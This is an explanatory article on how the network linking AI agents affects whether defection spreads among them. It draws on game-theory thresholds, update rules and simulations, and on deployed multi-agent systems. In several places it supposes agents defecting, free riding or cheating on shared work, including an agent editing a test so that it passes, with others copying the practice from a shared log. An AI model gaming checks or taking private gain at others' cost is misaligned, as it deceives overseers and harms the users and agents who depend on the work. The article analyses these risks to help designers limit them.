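# How the communication topology among AI agents shapes the spread of defection

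## Cooperation games, networks and what it means for defection to spread

An AI agent is a program in which a language model plans a step, carries it out with a tool (a web search, a file edit, a payment), reads the result and plans again. Several agents form a multi-agent system when one can affect what another does or knows, and the pattern of links among them is the system's topology. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) count as a link any channel through which one agent affects another, including a file system that both read and write.

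Defection means taking a private gain at a cost to others or to the group. Examples include free riding, breaking an agreement and cheating on shared work. Whether defection spreads from one agent to the whole group depends partly on the agents' training and instructions and partly on the topology, which a designer can often choose. Biologists and game theorists studied the same question in animals and people long before language models existed, and most of the vocabulary comes from them.

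### The games

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both earn R if both cooperate and P if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns T and the cooperator S. The payoffs are ordered T > R > P > S, so defecting earns more whatever the other player does, yet both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. For example, suppose two coding agents work on the same program and each is scored on how many tasks it closes. Running the full test suite before every change takes an agent time and mostly protects the other agent from broken code. Each agent closes more tasks by skipping the tests, but if both skip them, repairs take up so much time that both close fewer tasks than if both had run them.

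The donation game is a prisoner's dilemma whose payoffs depend on only two numbers, b and c. A cooperator loses c to give each neighbour a benefit b, where b is larger than c, and a defector loses nothing and gives nothing. With two players, T = b, R = b − c, P = 0 and S = −c. The coding agents fit this game if c is the time that testing takes and b is the repair time that testing saves the other agent.

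*A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs* (Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues, 2006) puts this game on a network. A cooperator with k neighbours, i of whom cooperate, earns ib − kc. A defector with j cooperating neighbours earns jb. Suppose b = 3, c = 1 and everyone has four neighbours. A cooperator with three cooperating neighbours earns 9 − 4 = 5, and a defector with one earns 3. But a defector in that cooperator's place would earn 9. In any position a player earns more by defecting, so cooperators can only keep up by having better neighbours. If everyone is linked to everyone else, nobody can have better neighbours, and selection always works against cooperators. When links are few, cooperators may sit mostly next to one another and share the benefits they produce, an effect called network reciprocity. Ohtsuki and colleagues found that this effect is strong enough to favour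 cooperation when, approximately, b/c > k.

Some situations that look like a prisoner's dilemma are really stag hunts or hawk-dove games. In the stag hunt, mutual cooperation is the best result for each player (R > T ≥ P > S), but cooperating alone is the worst. Two agents that maintain two halves of a program might both gain from moving to a new data format, but an agent that moves alone breaks its own half. An agent may therefore hold back because it doubts its partner will move, even if it has no wish to exploit anyone. In the hawk-dove game, mutual defection is the worst result for both players (T > R > S > P). For example, two agents may each prefer that the other repair a failed build, but if neither does, nothing ships. *Evolution of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas on Complex Networks* (Iyer and Killingback, 2016) reports separate simulations of the prisoner's dilemma, hawk-dove and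 coordination games (the class that includes the stag hunt). A result from one class of game should not be assumed to hold for another.

In the public goods game, each of n agents can contribute c to a pool, which is multiplied by r and split equally among all n, whether or not they contributed. If m agents contribute, each contributor earns rcm/n − c and each free rider earns rcm/n. The dilemma exists when r is between 1 and n, because each unit contributed then adds more than one unit to the group's total but returns less than one unit to the contributor. For example, five agents might rely on shared documentation, with c = 1 and r = 3. If all five maintain it, each earns 2. If one stops, it earns 2.4 and the other four earn 1.4 each. If all stop, they earn nothing.

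Much of this changes when the same players meet repeatedly and remember past rounds. An agent can then answer defection with defection, which gives its partner a reason to cooperate. Many people, and some artificial agents, are conditional cooperators, meaning they cooperate more when more of their neighbours cooperated before. But on a network, an agent that must choose one action towards all its neighbours cannot punish a defecting neighbour without also punishing the cooperators.

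### Degree, clustering and the common network shapes

An agent's degree, k, is the number of neighbours it has. A hub is an agent with far more links than most. Path length is the number of links on the shortest route between two agents. An agent's clustering is the fraction of possible links among its neighbours that exist. For example, four neighbours have six possible links among them, so if three of those exist, the agent's clustering is 0.5.

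The shapes below recur in theory and experiments. The examples in the last column are approximate, since real systems often combine several.

| Network of n agents | Degree | Clustering | Path length | Comparable agent system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | n − 1 for all | 1 | 1 | All-to-all debate; a shared repository or forum |
| Star | n − 1 for the hub, 1 for the rest | 0 | At most 2 | An orchestrator with workers |
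| Chain | 2, or 1 at the ends | 0 | Up to n − 1 | A pipeline, each agent passing work to the next |
| Ring | 2 for all | 0 (if n > 3) | Up to about n/2 | A review circle, each agent checking the next |
| Square lattice | 4, away from any edges | 0 | Grows with the square root of n | Controllers of adjacent road junctions |
| Small-world | Similar for most | High | Short | Close-knit teams with a few links across |
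| Random | Near the average for most | Near 0 if n is large and links are few | Short | Traders who meet by chance |
| Scale-free | Low for most, very high for a few | Varies | Short | An open forum where a few agents draw most replies |

In a small-world network, most links are local, but a few shortcuts bring distant agents within a few steps of each other. In a scale-free network, the number of agents with degree k falls roughly as a power of k, slowly enough that very large hubs can occur.

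Moltbook, an online forum where AI agents post and reply to one another, shows what values these measures take in a large population of agents. In *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook*, Hou and Ji (2026) collected its posts on 2 February 2026 and drew a link from each commenter to the agent it answered. The resulting network had 17,417 agents and 161,320 links, and the top tenth of agents received nearly half of the incoming interactions. Hou and Ji note that people set up these agents and wrote their prompts, so the pattern may owe as much to the owners and the platform as to the models.

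The links also have a direction, which the simple shapes don't show. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) reports that 19.7 percent of reply links run both ways, compared with 30 to 70 percent in some human online networks. Agents received replies from 11.7 others on average, but the median agent replied to only one.

The same analysis gives clustering of 0.470 when it averages over agents and 0.043 for the network as a whole. Both figures can be right, because the global measure is the share of all pairs of links meeting at an agent that close into a triangle, and hubs dominate it. An agent with 1,000 neighbours supplies 499,500 such pairs, nearly all of them open. *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) reports clustering of 0.109 for another sample, with an average path of 3.44 links and a longest path of 9. The reported density and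 average degree imply a few hundred agents at most, so these figures are hard to compare with those for the larger networks.

### How deployed agents are wired

Most working systems are simpler than Moltbook. Reid and colleagues consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups, and found that as of mid-2026 few organisations deliberately connected agents to one another. The main exception was coding tools, in which an orchestrating agent starts workers and gives each a part of the job. In customer service, a router agent may pass a query to a specialist, usually in a single hand-off with the full context, and often only one agent is active at a time. Agents that serve different people in one company also interact, without anyone planning it, through the documents, calendars and code they all edit.

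Anthropic's research product uses an orchestrator. According to the company's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, a lead agent typically starts three to five subagents in parallel. Each searches on its own and returns its findings, and a separate agent then adds the citations. The subagents cannot coordinate with one another, so the network is a star with a short chain leading to the citation agent.

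Two stars can behave quite differently, though. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared four ways of linking agents across six sets of practical tasks. In the "independent" design, agents send results to an aggregator that joins them together without checking. In the "centralized" design, an orchestrator directs the agents and reviews their results. The "decentralized" design links every agent to every other, and the "hybrid" design adds some links between workers to the orchestrator's star. The independent and centralized designs have almost the same layout, yet by a measure of the extra work that coordination failures cause, errors grew 17.2-fold in the independent design and 4.4-fold in the centralized one. Counting failed tasks instead gives much smaller factors, about 1.1 to 1.3 across the designs. These were honest errors, and an orchestrator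 that catches mistakes may not catch cheating. Still, the comparison shows that what the hub does with the traffic matters as well as its position.

The communication topology can also change while a system runs. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, normally uses subagents that report to the agent that started them, although named subagents can message each other. It also has an experimental team mode, off by default, in which teammates write directly to one another's mailboxes and can share a task list. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* warns that once a user has enabled this mode, a subagent that the lead agent names starts as a teammate, so a team can form without the user asking for one. The topology then changes from a star to something close to a complete network.

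Agents can be densely linked without messaging one another. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini ran 16 agents on one code repository with no orchestrator and no messaging. Each agent claimed a task by writing a small text file, worked on its own copy of the code, merged in the others' changes and pushed the result back. For the spread of a bad practice, this arrangement is closer to a complete network than to a star with the repository at the centre. Every agent could read and build on every other's work, and a repository passes on all changes unless someone adds tests to challenge or block them. The spread is slowed only by the time between each agent's checks of the repository.

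### Who affects whom, who sees whom, who copies whom

So far "link" has meant three different relations. The interaction graph links two agents when one's actions affect the other's payoff. The message graph links an agent to those whose messages or work it can see. The copying graph links an agent to those whose behaviour it may adopt.

The interaction graph, the message graph and the copying graph can all differ in a system of just six agents. Suppose two firms share three computers. Agents A, C and E belong to one firm, and B, D and F belong to the other. A shares a computer with B, C with D, and E with F. An agent that hogs its computer slows down only the agent it shares with, so the interaction graph is three separate pairs. Agent A keeps the usage log, and the other five report to A without seeing each other's reports, so the message graph is a star around A. Every night each firm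 copies the settings of its best-performing agent to its other two, so the copying graph is two triangles, A–C–E and B–D–F.

Now B starts to hog the computer it shares with A. Agent A loses time and can see why. B's score rises, its firm copies B's settings to D and F, and the next day C and E slow down too. C has never interacted with B or received a message from it, yet B's defection has reached C in two steps, one along the copying graph and one along the interaction graph. A graph of who talks to whom would show neither step. All the losses fall on the first firm, while the second does the copying, so the second firm's scores give it no reason to stop.

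In *Evolutionary graph theory* (2007), Ohtsuki, Pacheco and Nowak studied this kind of mismatch, calling the copying graph the replacement graph. In their model, cooperation does best when the interaction and copying graphs are identical, and selection never favours it when the two share no links, as here. Without shared links, a cooperator's help goes only to agents outside the group in which its behaviour can spread, so it cannot help cooperation spread within that group.

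Partial mismatch between whom an agent plays with and whom it copies is common, even in models not designed to study it. In public goods games on a network, each agent usually hosts a group made up of itself and its neighbours. An agent therefore shares a pool with its neighbours' neighbours, but copies only its direct neighbours. *Bipartite Graphs as Models of Population Structures in Evolutionary Multiplayer Games* points out this assumption, which most two-player models do not make.

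The Moltbook figures describe only part of the message graph, because they record who replied to whom. A post may have many more readers than repliers, so the graph of possible exposure is far denser than the graph of replies.

### Copying what pays, adopting what is seen

Most of the mathematical work assumes that agents copy successful strategies. In the version that *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* describes as social learning, a randomly chosen agent reconsiders its behaviour and copies a neighbour with probability proportional to that neighbour's payoff. If one defecting neighbour has a payoff of 6 and two cooperating neighbours have payoffs of 2 each, the agent defects with probability 6/10. Among AI agents, the copying might happen through an operator who reuses the best agent's prompt, as in the six-agent example, or through further training on whatever scored highest.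 The same process can slow the spread of defection, because defectors benefit at the expense of cooperators. In the donation game, a defector surrounded by other defectors earns nothing, so other agents have little reason to copy it.

Spread by exposure has no such limit, because an agent adopts a behaviour from seeing it, whether or not it was rewarded. A language model tends to continue patterns in the text it is given, so an agent that reads in a shared log how a teammate edited a test to make it pass may treat this as normal practice on the project. The message graph matters most for this kind of spread. Conditional cooperation is similar in that it responds to what neighbours did and ignores how well they scored, but it usually concerns neighbours whose actions also affect the agent's payoff.

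Fining defectors should slow the copying of successful defectors, provided the fine lowers the scores that agents or operators compare. It may do little against exposure if the fined behaviour stays in a log that every agent can read. Hiding the agents' work from one another prevents that exposure, but an operator who clones the top scorer will still spread defection if that agent is a defector.

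A group can also fill with defectors without defection spreading from one agent to another. Many deployed agents are copies of one model with the same instructions, and Reid and colleagues warn that a single flaw can then appear across the whole population at once. If a certain prompt leads a model to defect in 60 percent of runs, a team of six copies will contain three or four defectors on average, even if no agent can see or affect another. Something similar happened, without any defection, when Carlini's 16 agents reached the Linux kernel. They all hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. The task probably explains much of this, since every agent faced the same next obstacle, but a log of 16 agents doing the same thing within hours looks very much like contagion. Running the same agents on the same task with the links between them cut, and counting how many still defect,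 would help distinguish contagion from a shared flaw.

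## Mathematical conditions under which a network favours cooperation

The rule b/c > k is a condition for selection to favour cooperation in a narrow sense. A network of N agents starts with one cooperator at a random position, and the rest are defectors. Each agent plays the donation game with all its neighbours and either always cooperates or always defects, whatever they do. Occasionally an agent copies a neighbour's behaviour. Eventually all agents behave alike, because a behaviour that has died out can't be copied. If payoffs had no influence on copying, cooperation would take over with probability 1/N. Selection "favours" cooperation if payoffs raise that probability above 1/N.

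Ohtsuki and colleagues derived the rule for the social learning described earlier, in which a random agent copies a neighbour, with fitter neighbours more likely to be copied. They call this death-birth updating. Fitness is 1 − w + wP, where P is the agent's payoff and w is small, so payoffs have only a slight effect on who is copied (weak selection). New behaviours appear so rarely that each one takes over or dies out before the next arises (rare mutation). The network never changes, N is much larger than k, and the interaction graph and copying graph are the same.

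A network that favours cooperation can raise a lone cooperator's chance of taking over only slightly. *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* (Allen, Lippner and colleagues, 2016) gives a formula for this probability. With 100 agents, four neighbours each, b = 6 and c = 1, and with each agent's average payoff per neighbour entering its fitness with weight 0.01, a lone cooperator takes over with probability 1.2 percent, compared with 1 percent without selection. A lone defector among cooperators takes over with probability 0.8 percent. Selection therefore favours cooperation, but nearly every lone cooperator still dies out.

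### The rule on a ring

On a ring, cooperation that starts with a single agent can spread only between neighbours, so the cooperators always form one unbroken block. Four agents at each end of the block determine whether it grows or shrinks there: the last cooperator, the first defector, and the agent behind each of them.

| | Cooperator behind the border | Cooperator at the border | Defector at the border | Defector behind the border |
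|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff | 2b − 2c | b − 2c | b | 0 |
| b = 3, c = 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| b = 1.5, c = 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

The border moves only if one of the two agents beside it updates, and both are equally likely to do so.

When the border cooperator updates, its neighbours are the cooperator behind it, with a payoff of 2b − 2c, and the border defector, with a payoff of b. It is more likely to stay a cooperator than to become a defector if 2b − 2c > b, or b > 2c.

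Suppose instead that the border defector updates. Its neighbours are the border cooperator, whose payoff is b − 2c, and the defector behind it, whose payoff is 0. It is more likely to become a cooperator than to remain a defector if b − 2c > 0, which again means b > 2c.

So the block of cooperators tends to grow when b/c > 2, where 2 is the number of neighbours each agent has on a ring. The border defector earns more than the border cooperator at any b and c, but the two never compete directly under death-birth updating. Each competes with the agent just behind the other, and in both contests the cooperator has one more cooperating neighbour than the defector. Nowak and May had already seen clusters of cooperators survive in this way in lattice simulations in 1992.

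A lone cooperator is worse off than one at the edge of a cluster, because both its neighbours are defectors and it must become a defector if it updates. In *Evolutionary games on cycles*, Ohtsuki and Nowak (2006) derived the exact condition that accounts for such cases, b/c > 2 + 4/(N − 4). The threshold is 2.04 for 100 agents, 2.67 for ten and 6 for five.

With more than two neighbours the block can break into pieces, so Ohtsuki and colleagues used an approximation that tracks only pairs of linked agents. When an agent updates, a cooperator and a defector among its neighbours each have k − 1 other neighbours. Because agents copy locally, each of these has a 1/(k − 1) chance of sharing the behaviour of the cooperator or defector it is linked to through recent copying, and otherwise resembles a random member of the population. The cooperator therefore has, on average, one more cooperating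 neighbour than the defector has. That extra neighbour adds b to the cooperator's payoff, while helping all k of its own neighbours subtracts ck, so the cooperator has the higher payoff when b > ck.

The approximation matched simulations with 100 and 500 agents well on rings, lattices and random networks. It matched slightly less well on scale-free networks, where k is an average over agents with very different numbers of neighbours.

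### How the update rule changes the result

Under the rule that Ohtsuki and colleagues call imitation, the updating agent also considers its own payoff and may keep its behaviour. On the ring, the border cooperator now chooses among three agents: itself (b − 2c), the cooperator behind it (2b − 2c) and the border defector (b). Under weak selection, it picks the defector less than a third of the time if b is below the average of the three payoffs, (4b − 4c)/3, which requires b > 4c. The border defector's choice leads to the same condition. The threshold has doubled from 2 to 4 because the border defector's high payoff now makes it more likely to keep defecting. For k neighbours, the condition is b/c > k + 2.

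Under birth-death updating, selection never favours cooperation. The model picks an agent to reproduce, with fitter agents more likely to be picked, and that agent's behaviour replaces a random neighbour's. On a ring, the border between cooperators and defectors moves only when an agent at the border reproduces across it. The cooperator there earns b − 2c and the defector earns b, so the cooperator always earns 2c less, and agents behind the border don't affect which way it moves. *Fixation Probabilities for Any Configuration of Two Strategies on Regular Graphs* (Chen, McAvoy and Nowak, 2016) found that this result holds for any starting number and arrangement of cooperators, provided all agents have the same number of neighbours.

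Zukewich, Kurella and colleagues (2013), in *Consolidating Birth-Death and Death-Birth Processes in Structured Populations*, found it troubling that so much depends on the order of birth and death, since natural populations follow no strict order. They proposed mixing the two rules. If a fraction δ of steps are death-birth and the rest birth-death, cooperation is favoured when b/c > k/δ, as Brewster, Huang and colleagues (2026) report in *Mixed updating in structured populations*. With four neighbours and an even mixture, b/c must exceed 8.

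For AI agents, the order depends on how an operator replaces them. If the operator picks an agent at random and replaces it with a copy of one of its more successful neighbours, the process is close to death-birth updating. If the operator instead picks a high-scoring agent and installs its prompt in some neighbour, without checking how that neighbour's other contacts are doing, the process is close to birth-death updating. The second procedure is probably more natural for an operator who wants to scale up what works, and under it a sparse network does not help cooperation.

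### Small and dense networks

The rule b/c > k assumes that N is much larger than k, which is rarely true of a team of AI agents. For death-birth updating on a network where everyone has k neighbours, Allen and colleagues give the exact weak-selection condition:

b/c > (N − 2)/(N/k − 2)

With 100 agents and four neighbours each (N = 100, k = 4), the right-hand side is 98/(25 − 2), or about 4.26, so the simple rule is nearly right. With ten agents and four neighbours each, it is 8/(2.5 − 2) = 16. With eight agents and four neighbours each, the denominator is zero and no ratio is high enough to favour cooperation.

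The same happens whenever each agent has links to half the group or more. In a complete network k = N − 1, and the formula gives a threshold of −(N − 1). A negative threshold means that selection opposes cooperation at every benefit-to-cost ratio and can favour spite (paying a cost to harm others). In a complete network, a cooperator has one fewer cooperating neighbour than a defector has, because it is not its own neighbour.

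Allen and colleagues also computed the threshold for every small network. Four agents can form six different connected networks, and selection can favour cooperation only in the chain, when b/c > 4. It can do so in 7 of the 21 networks of five agents and 43 of the 112 networks of six. So for teams of the size most developers build, copying under these rules works against cooperation in most layouts.

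### The condition for any network

In most real networks, agents have different numbers of neighbours. Allen and colleagues analyse these networks by tracing each agent's behaviour backwards. An agent copied its current behaviour from a neighbour, which had copied it from one of its own neighbours, and so on. Under weak selection, this trail is approximately a random walk. If the trails of two agents meet, both agents got their behaviour from the same source and so behave alike. Two agents therefore behave alike more of the time if their trails tend to meet sooner.

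Let t₁, t₂ and t₃ be the average meeting times for trails that start at the two ends of a random walk of one, two and three steps. Selection favours cooperation when

b(t₃ − t₁) > ct₂

Two agents that compete to be copied by the same neighbour are two steps apart. A cooperator always incurs c, while its rival incurs c only when it cooperates too, and t₂ measures how much of the time the two differ. The cooperator receives help from agents one step away, while its rival receives help from agents one step beyond the rival, which are three steps from the cooperator. If t₃ is larger than t₁, the cooperator's neighbours resemble it more than the rival's neighbours do, so it gets more help. The threshold is t₂/(t₃ − t₁).

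A ring of ten agents can be used to check the formula. If exactly one of the two trails moves at each step, trails that start d places apart take d(10 − d) steps on average to meet, which is 9 for one place, 16 for two and 21 for three. A one-step walk always ends one place from its start, so t₁ = 9. A two-step walk returns to its start half the time and otherwise ends two places away, so t₂ = 8. A three-step walk ends one place away with probability 3/4 and three places away with probability 1/4, so t₃ = 12. The threshold is 8/(12 − 9) ≈ 2.67, as before. For irregular networks, a computer can find the meeting times by solving a system of linear equations, one for each pair of agents.

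Allen and colleagues calculated the benefit-to-cost ratio above which selection favours cooperation for 1.3 million random networks of 100 to 150 agents. Such a threshold existed in 71 percent of the networks, and it was always above the average degree. It tended to rise with average degree until cooperation became impossible, but it varied widely among networks with the same average degree. Even the full list of degrees does not determine the threshold, since some six-agent networks have the same list but different thresholds.

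The threshold also depends on link strength. If an agent has ten equal partners, the threshold in a large network is 10. If it instead has half its interactions with one partner, which also has half its interactions with the agent, and divides the rest equally among the other nine, the threshold falls to 3.6. Allen, Lippner and Nowak (2019), in *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs*, call this number the effective degree. As one partner's share of the interactions approaches 100%, the effective degree approaches 1, and selection then favours any cooperation whose benefit exceeds its cost. An agent with many contacts may therefore be better placed to cooperate than its degree suggests, as long as it does most of its work with one steady partner and mostly copies that partner.

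The threshold determines only whether selection favours or opposes cooperation. *Fixation probabilities in evolutionary dynamics under weak selection* (2019) warns against using it alone to rank networks by how well they support the emergence of cooperation.

### Why a star fails, and how joining stars helps

A star network on its own does not favour cooperation at any benefit-to-cost ratio. The simple rule would suggest that it suits cooperation well, because its average degree is just under 2.

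The outer agents have only one neighbour, the hub, so when one of them updates it copies the hub regardless of payoffs. Payoffs matter only when the hub updates and the outer agents compete to be copied. They all receive the same help from the hub, but those that cooperate also lose c. A cooperating outer agent's payoff is therefore always c lower than a defecting one's, however large b is. In terms of meeting times, a walk of one step and a walk of three steps both lead from an outer agent to the hub, so t₁ = t₃ and the benefit term disappears.

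Giving the hub another agent to copy solves this problem. If two large stars of equal size are joined by a link between their hubs, the threshold is 5/2. When one hub updates, it compares its own outer agents with the other hub, whose payoff depends on a separate set of outer agents. Those agents have mostly copied their hub, so a hub that cooperates tends to have cooperating outer agents and a higher payoff than a hub that defects.

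Fotouhi, Momeni and colleagues (2018), in *Conjoining uncooperative societies facilitates evolution of cooperation*, studied many such combinations, including joined cliques (groups in which everyone is linked to everyone else). The thresholds below are for large groups under death-birth updating, with payoffs averaged over neighbours, and n is the number of agents in each clique.

| Structure | Threshold for b/c | If n = 100 |
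|---|---|---|
| One star or one clique | None | None |
| Two cliques with one link between them | About n² | 10,000 |
| Two cliques joined through a chain of two extra agents | About 4n | 400 |
| Ten cliques in a ring | About 1.25n | 125 |
| Two equal stars joined at their hubs | 2.5 | |
| Two equal stars with one extra agent between their hubs | 3 | |
| A top hub linked to hubs that each have many outer agents | 2 | |
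| Many stars with their hubs in a ring | 1.5 | |

Joining cliques makes cooperation possible in principle, but the benefit-to-cost ratios needed are mostly unattainable because the groups are still dense. Smaller groups need much lower ratios. For 100 agents in equal cliques, with very weak links between every pair of cliques, a formula from Allen and colleagues gives a threshold of 2,401 for two groups of 50, about 10.8 for ten groups of ten, about 4.3 for twenty groups of five, and 1 for fifty pairs. A designer who wants to protect cooperation by dividing agents into groups should therefore make the groups small. The drawback is that a behaviour may take a very long time to spread between groups, which the threshold does not measure.

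An orchestrator whose workers copy only from it matches the lone star, and a hierarchy of orchestrators matches the top hub with lower hubs. By the thresholds, the hierarchy is far better for cooperation, but the thresholds average over where the first cooperator or defector appears, and in a star that starting position matters more than the payoffs. Brewster and colleagues give formulas for the probability that a behaviour with no effect on fitness takes over. In a star of ten agents under death-birth updating, this probability is 1/2 if the behaviour starts at the hub and 1/18 if it starts at an outer agent. Weak selection changes these figures only slightly, so a defecting orchestrator has about an even chance of converting its whole team, even in a network where selection works against defection. Under birth-death updating the order reverses, to 1/82 for the hub and 9/82 for an outer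 agent, because the outer agents constantly replace the hub's behaviour with their own.

### When agents help one set of neighbours and copy another

So far each agent has copied the same agents it plays with. Ohtsuki, Nowak and Pacheco (2007), in *Breaking the symmetry between interaction and replacement in evolutionary dynamics on graphs*, put a number on the cost of a mismatch between the two graphs. Each agent has h neighbours in the interaction graph and g in the copying graph, and l of these are the same agents. For large networks with death-birth updating and weak selection, the condition is

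b/c > hg/l

Suppose h = g = 4. If the two sets of neighbours are identical, l = 4 and the threshold is 16/4 = 4, which matches the old rule. If only two neighbours are shared, l = 2 and the threshold doubles to 16/2 = 8. With one shared neighbour, the threshold is 16, and with none, as in the example of the two firms, no ratio is high enough.

The formula treats h and g alike, so it doesn't matter which of the two graphs is denser. When Ohtsuki and Nowak kept copying on a ring but let everyone interact with everyone, selection opposed cooperation in the donation game under all three update rules, as in a complete network. The meeting-time method covers the reverse case, in which any agent can copy any other. All pairs of trails then take equally long to meet, so a cooperator's partners are no more cooperative than anyone else's, and no benefit-to-cost ratio is high enough for selection to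 favour cooperation. Dividing a company's agents into small working groups therefore doesn't protect cooperation if the company draws on the whole fleet when choosing whose settings to reuse.

Overlap matters less in some other games. In the snowdrift (hawk-dove) game, Ohtsuki, Nowak and Pacheco found that selection can favour cooperators even with no overlap. *Evolution of cooperation in multiplex networks through asymmetry between interaction and replacement* reports simulations of public goods games under death-birth or imitation updating. With interaction limited to direct neighbours, widening the range of copying at first lowered cooperation, as the theory would suggest, but when the range grew wider still, cooperation recovered or at least stopped falling.

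### One-way links

The any-network formula assumes that every link runs both ways with equal weight. Many links between agents do not, including most reply links on Moltbook. The effect on cooperation then depends on whether the help or the copying runs one way.

Cooperation can spread on a large ring even when help is not returned, as long as agents can still copy either neighbour. In the simplest case, each agent helps only the agent on its right, at cost c. Where cooperators on the left meet defectors on the right, the two cooperators nearest the border each earn b − c, the border defector earns b, and the defector behind it earns 0. If the border cooperator updates, its defecting neighbour has an advantage of c over its cooperating one. If the border defector updates, its cooperating neighbour has an advantage of b − c. Cooperation is therefore favoured when b − c > c, which means b/c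 must exceed 2, just as with two-way help. The border at the other end of the block of cooperators gives the same condition.

One-way copying is more damaging. If each agent on the ring can copy only the agent on its left, death-birth updating gives it a single option, so payoffs have no effect. In a chain where each agent copies the one before it, the first agent copies nobody, so its behaviour eventually spreads to everyone, whatever it earns. A defector therefore always takes over if it is first in the chain and always dies out if it is anywhere else.

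An older result covers behaviours whose advantage is fixed, regardless of what others do. According to Ohtsuki and Nowak, Lieberman and colleagues showed in 2005 that such a behaviour takes over a network as easily as a complete network if each agent's total incoming and outgoing link weights are equal. The one-way ring meets this condition. The proof assumes birth-death updating and does not cover the donation game, where the advantage depends on the neighbours.

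### Which assumptions language-model agents break

The most obvious problem is the assumption of weak selection. *Intriguing effects of selection intensity on the evolution of prosocial behaviors* notes that much of the theory on cooperation relies on it. In simulations by Allen and colleagues, the any-network formula stayed accurate when cooperating reduced an agent's fitness by up to 2.5 percent. An operator who discards every prompt except the top scorer's is applying far stronger selection than that. On a ring, the strength of selection matters little, because both comparisons at the border still depend on whether b exceeds 2c. For networks in general, no efficient method can handle strong selection unless P = NP.

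Changes of behaviour are not rare. An agent may start or stop defecting because a user reworded the task, because the vendor updated the model, or by chance. Allen and colleagues extend their condition to the case where a fraction u of updates ignore the neighbours and pick a behaviour at random. They count cooperation as favoured if cooperators make up more than half the population on average. On a very large ring, the threshold is 2.3 when u is 1 percent, 3.2 when it is 10 percent and 7.5 when it is 50 percent. It rises because random changes break up the clusters that cooperators depend on. Real agents would not pick at random, and a model's bias towards defection would lower the average share of cooperators. Under weak selection, even a small bias could outweigh the network's effect.

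The agents in these models also cannot remember past interactions or choose which neighbours to help. A language-model agent can refuse to help a partner that cheated it while continuing to help the others. Ohtsuki and Nowak expected that combining such reciprocity with local interaction would make the conditions for cooperation easier to meet, so b/c > k may be stricter than necessary for agents that remember their partners. Language-model agents can also drop partners, which a fixed network does not allow.

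Payoffs may change as the agents act, for example when defectors deplete a resource that everyone needs. *Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations* (2026) extends the meeting-time method to such games, tracking trails in threes as well as in pairs. It still assumes that links run both ways.

All these thresholds depend on agents preferring to copy neighbours that do well. When behaviour spreads by exposure instead, w = 0 and the ratio b/c has no effect. A defector's chance of taking over then depends only on its position in the copying graph. Under death-birth updating with two-way links, that chance is proportional to its number of neighbours.

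## Computer simulations of cooperation on lattices and other networks

The rule b/c > k and similar rules assume that payoffs barely affect who copies whom. Simulations can drop that assumption and let payoffs alone determine who is copied. A programmer places agents on a network, gives each one a behaviour and a rule for changing it (an update rule), and simulates thousands of rounds. However, each result holds only for the games and update rules simulated, and some early conclusions turned out to depend on a detail of the update rule.

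### The spatial prisoner's dilemma

In *Necessity and Chance*, May describes the simulation that he and Nowak published in 1992. Agents fill a square lattice, and each either always cooperates or always defects. In every round, an agent plays with its eight neighbours and with itself, which May considers reasonable if each site stands for an organised group. Two cooperators earn 1 each, a defector earns T from a cooperator (with T above 1), and all other payoffs are zero. All agents then update at once, without chance or memory, by copying the highest scorer among themselves and their eight neighbours.

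Suppose T = 1.9 and a two-by-two block of cooperators is surrounded by defectors. Each cooperator scores 4, from its three partners and itself. A defector beside the block touches at most two cooperators, so it scores at most 3.8. The twelve defectors around the block each touch a cooperator that scores 4, so they all switch to cooperating.

The block is now four by four. The cooperators at its corners still score 4, the others along its edges score 6 and the four in the middle score 9. A defector along one side touches at most three cooperators and scores at most 5.7, but it has a cooperator scoring 6 next to it. The defector diagonally outside a corner has one cooperating neighbor, which scores 4, while its defecting neighbors score at most 3.8. So the whole surrounding ring switches to cooperation again, and the block grows to six by six. As long as T < 2, so that 2T < 4 and 3T < 6, the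 block keeps growing this way until it meets another cluster.

Defectors can spread too. A defector at the corner of a block of defectors touches five cooperators and earns 5T, while no cooperator can earn more than 9. If T is above 1.8, the corner defector converts every cooperator it touches. Between 1.8 and 2, clusters of either type can grow into the other, and both types persist in patterns that keep changing. The share of cooperators hovers around 0.318 from almost any starting arrangement. May and Nowak derived that number, 12 ln 2 − 8, from the symmetrical pattern that grows from a single defector, and May admits that they do not know why it also fits the disordered patterns. In a well-mixed population playing the same game, all agents end up defecting, compared with about two thirds on the lattice.

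*From Local Payoffs to Global Instabilities* (2026) traces these unsettled patterns to small, unstable arrangements of agents, which also explain why the chaos depends on the initial share of cooperators. In some games, a tiny difference between two starting arrangements should disappear over time, but a larger one keeps the two simulations from converging. So even when the rule has no randomness, it may be much easier to predict the share of defectors than which agents will defect.

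### Updating together or one at a time

In *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations* (1993), Huberman and Glance objected that Nowak and May's result depended on all agents updating at the same instant, which real agents rarely do. They reran the simulation on a 99 by 99 lattice of agents with one defector in the centre, and let at most one agent update at any moment. Within about a hundred generations, every agent was defecting. The same happened from any starting arrangement that included at least one defector.

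The two-by-two block helps to explain the difference. The block stays square when all twelve surrounding defectors switch together. If only one switches, it forms a bump on the block, and some defector beside the bump then touches three cooperators. With T = 1.9, that defector scores 5.7, while no cooperator scores more than 5. Any cooperator touching the defector, including an original member of the block, will copy it at its next turn. Huberman and Glance also let agents compare out-of-date scores, which restores some of the effect of a common clock. More cooperation survived with longer delays.

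Nowak, Bonhoeffer and May replied in 1994. May reports that they scattered the sites irregularly, let lower scorers sometimes win, and updated the sites continuously instead of all at once. The symmetrical patterns disappeared, but cooperators and defectors still coexisted over a wide range of T values.

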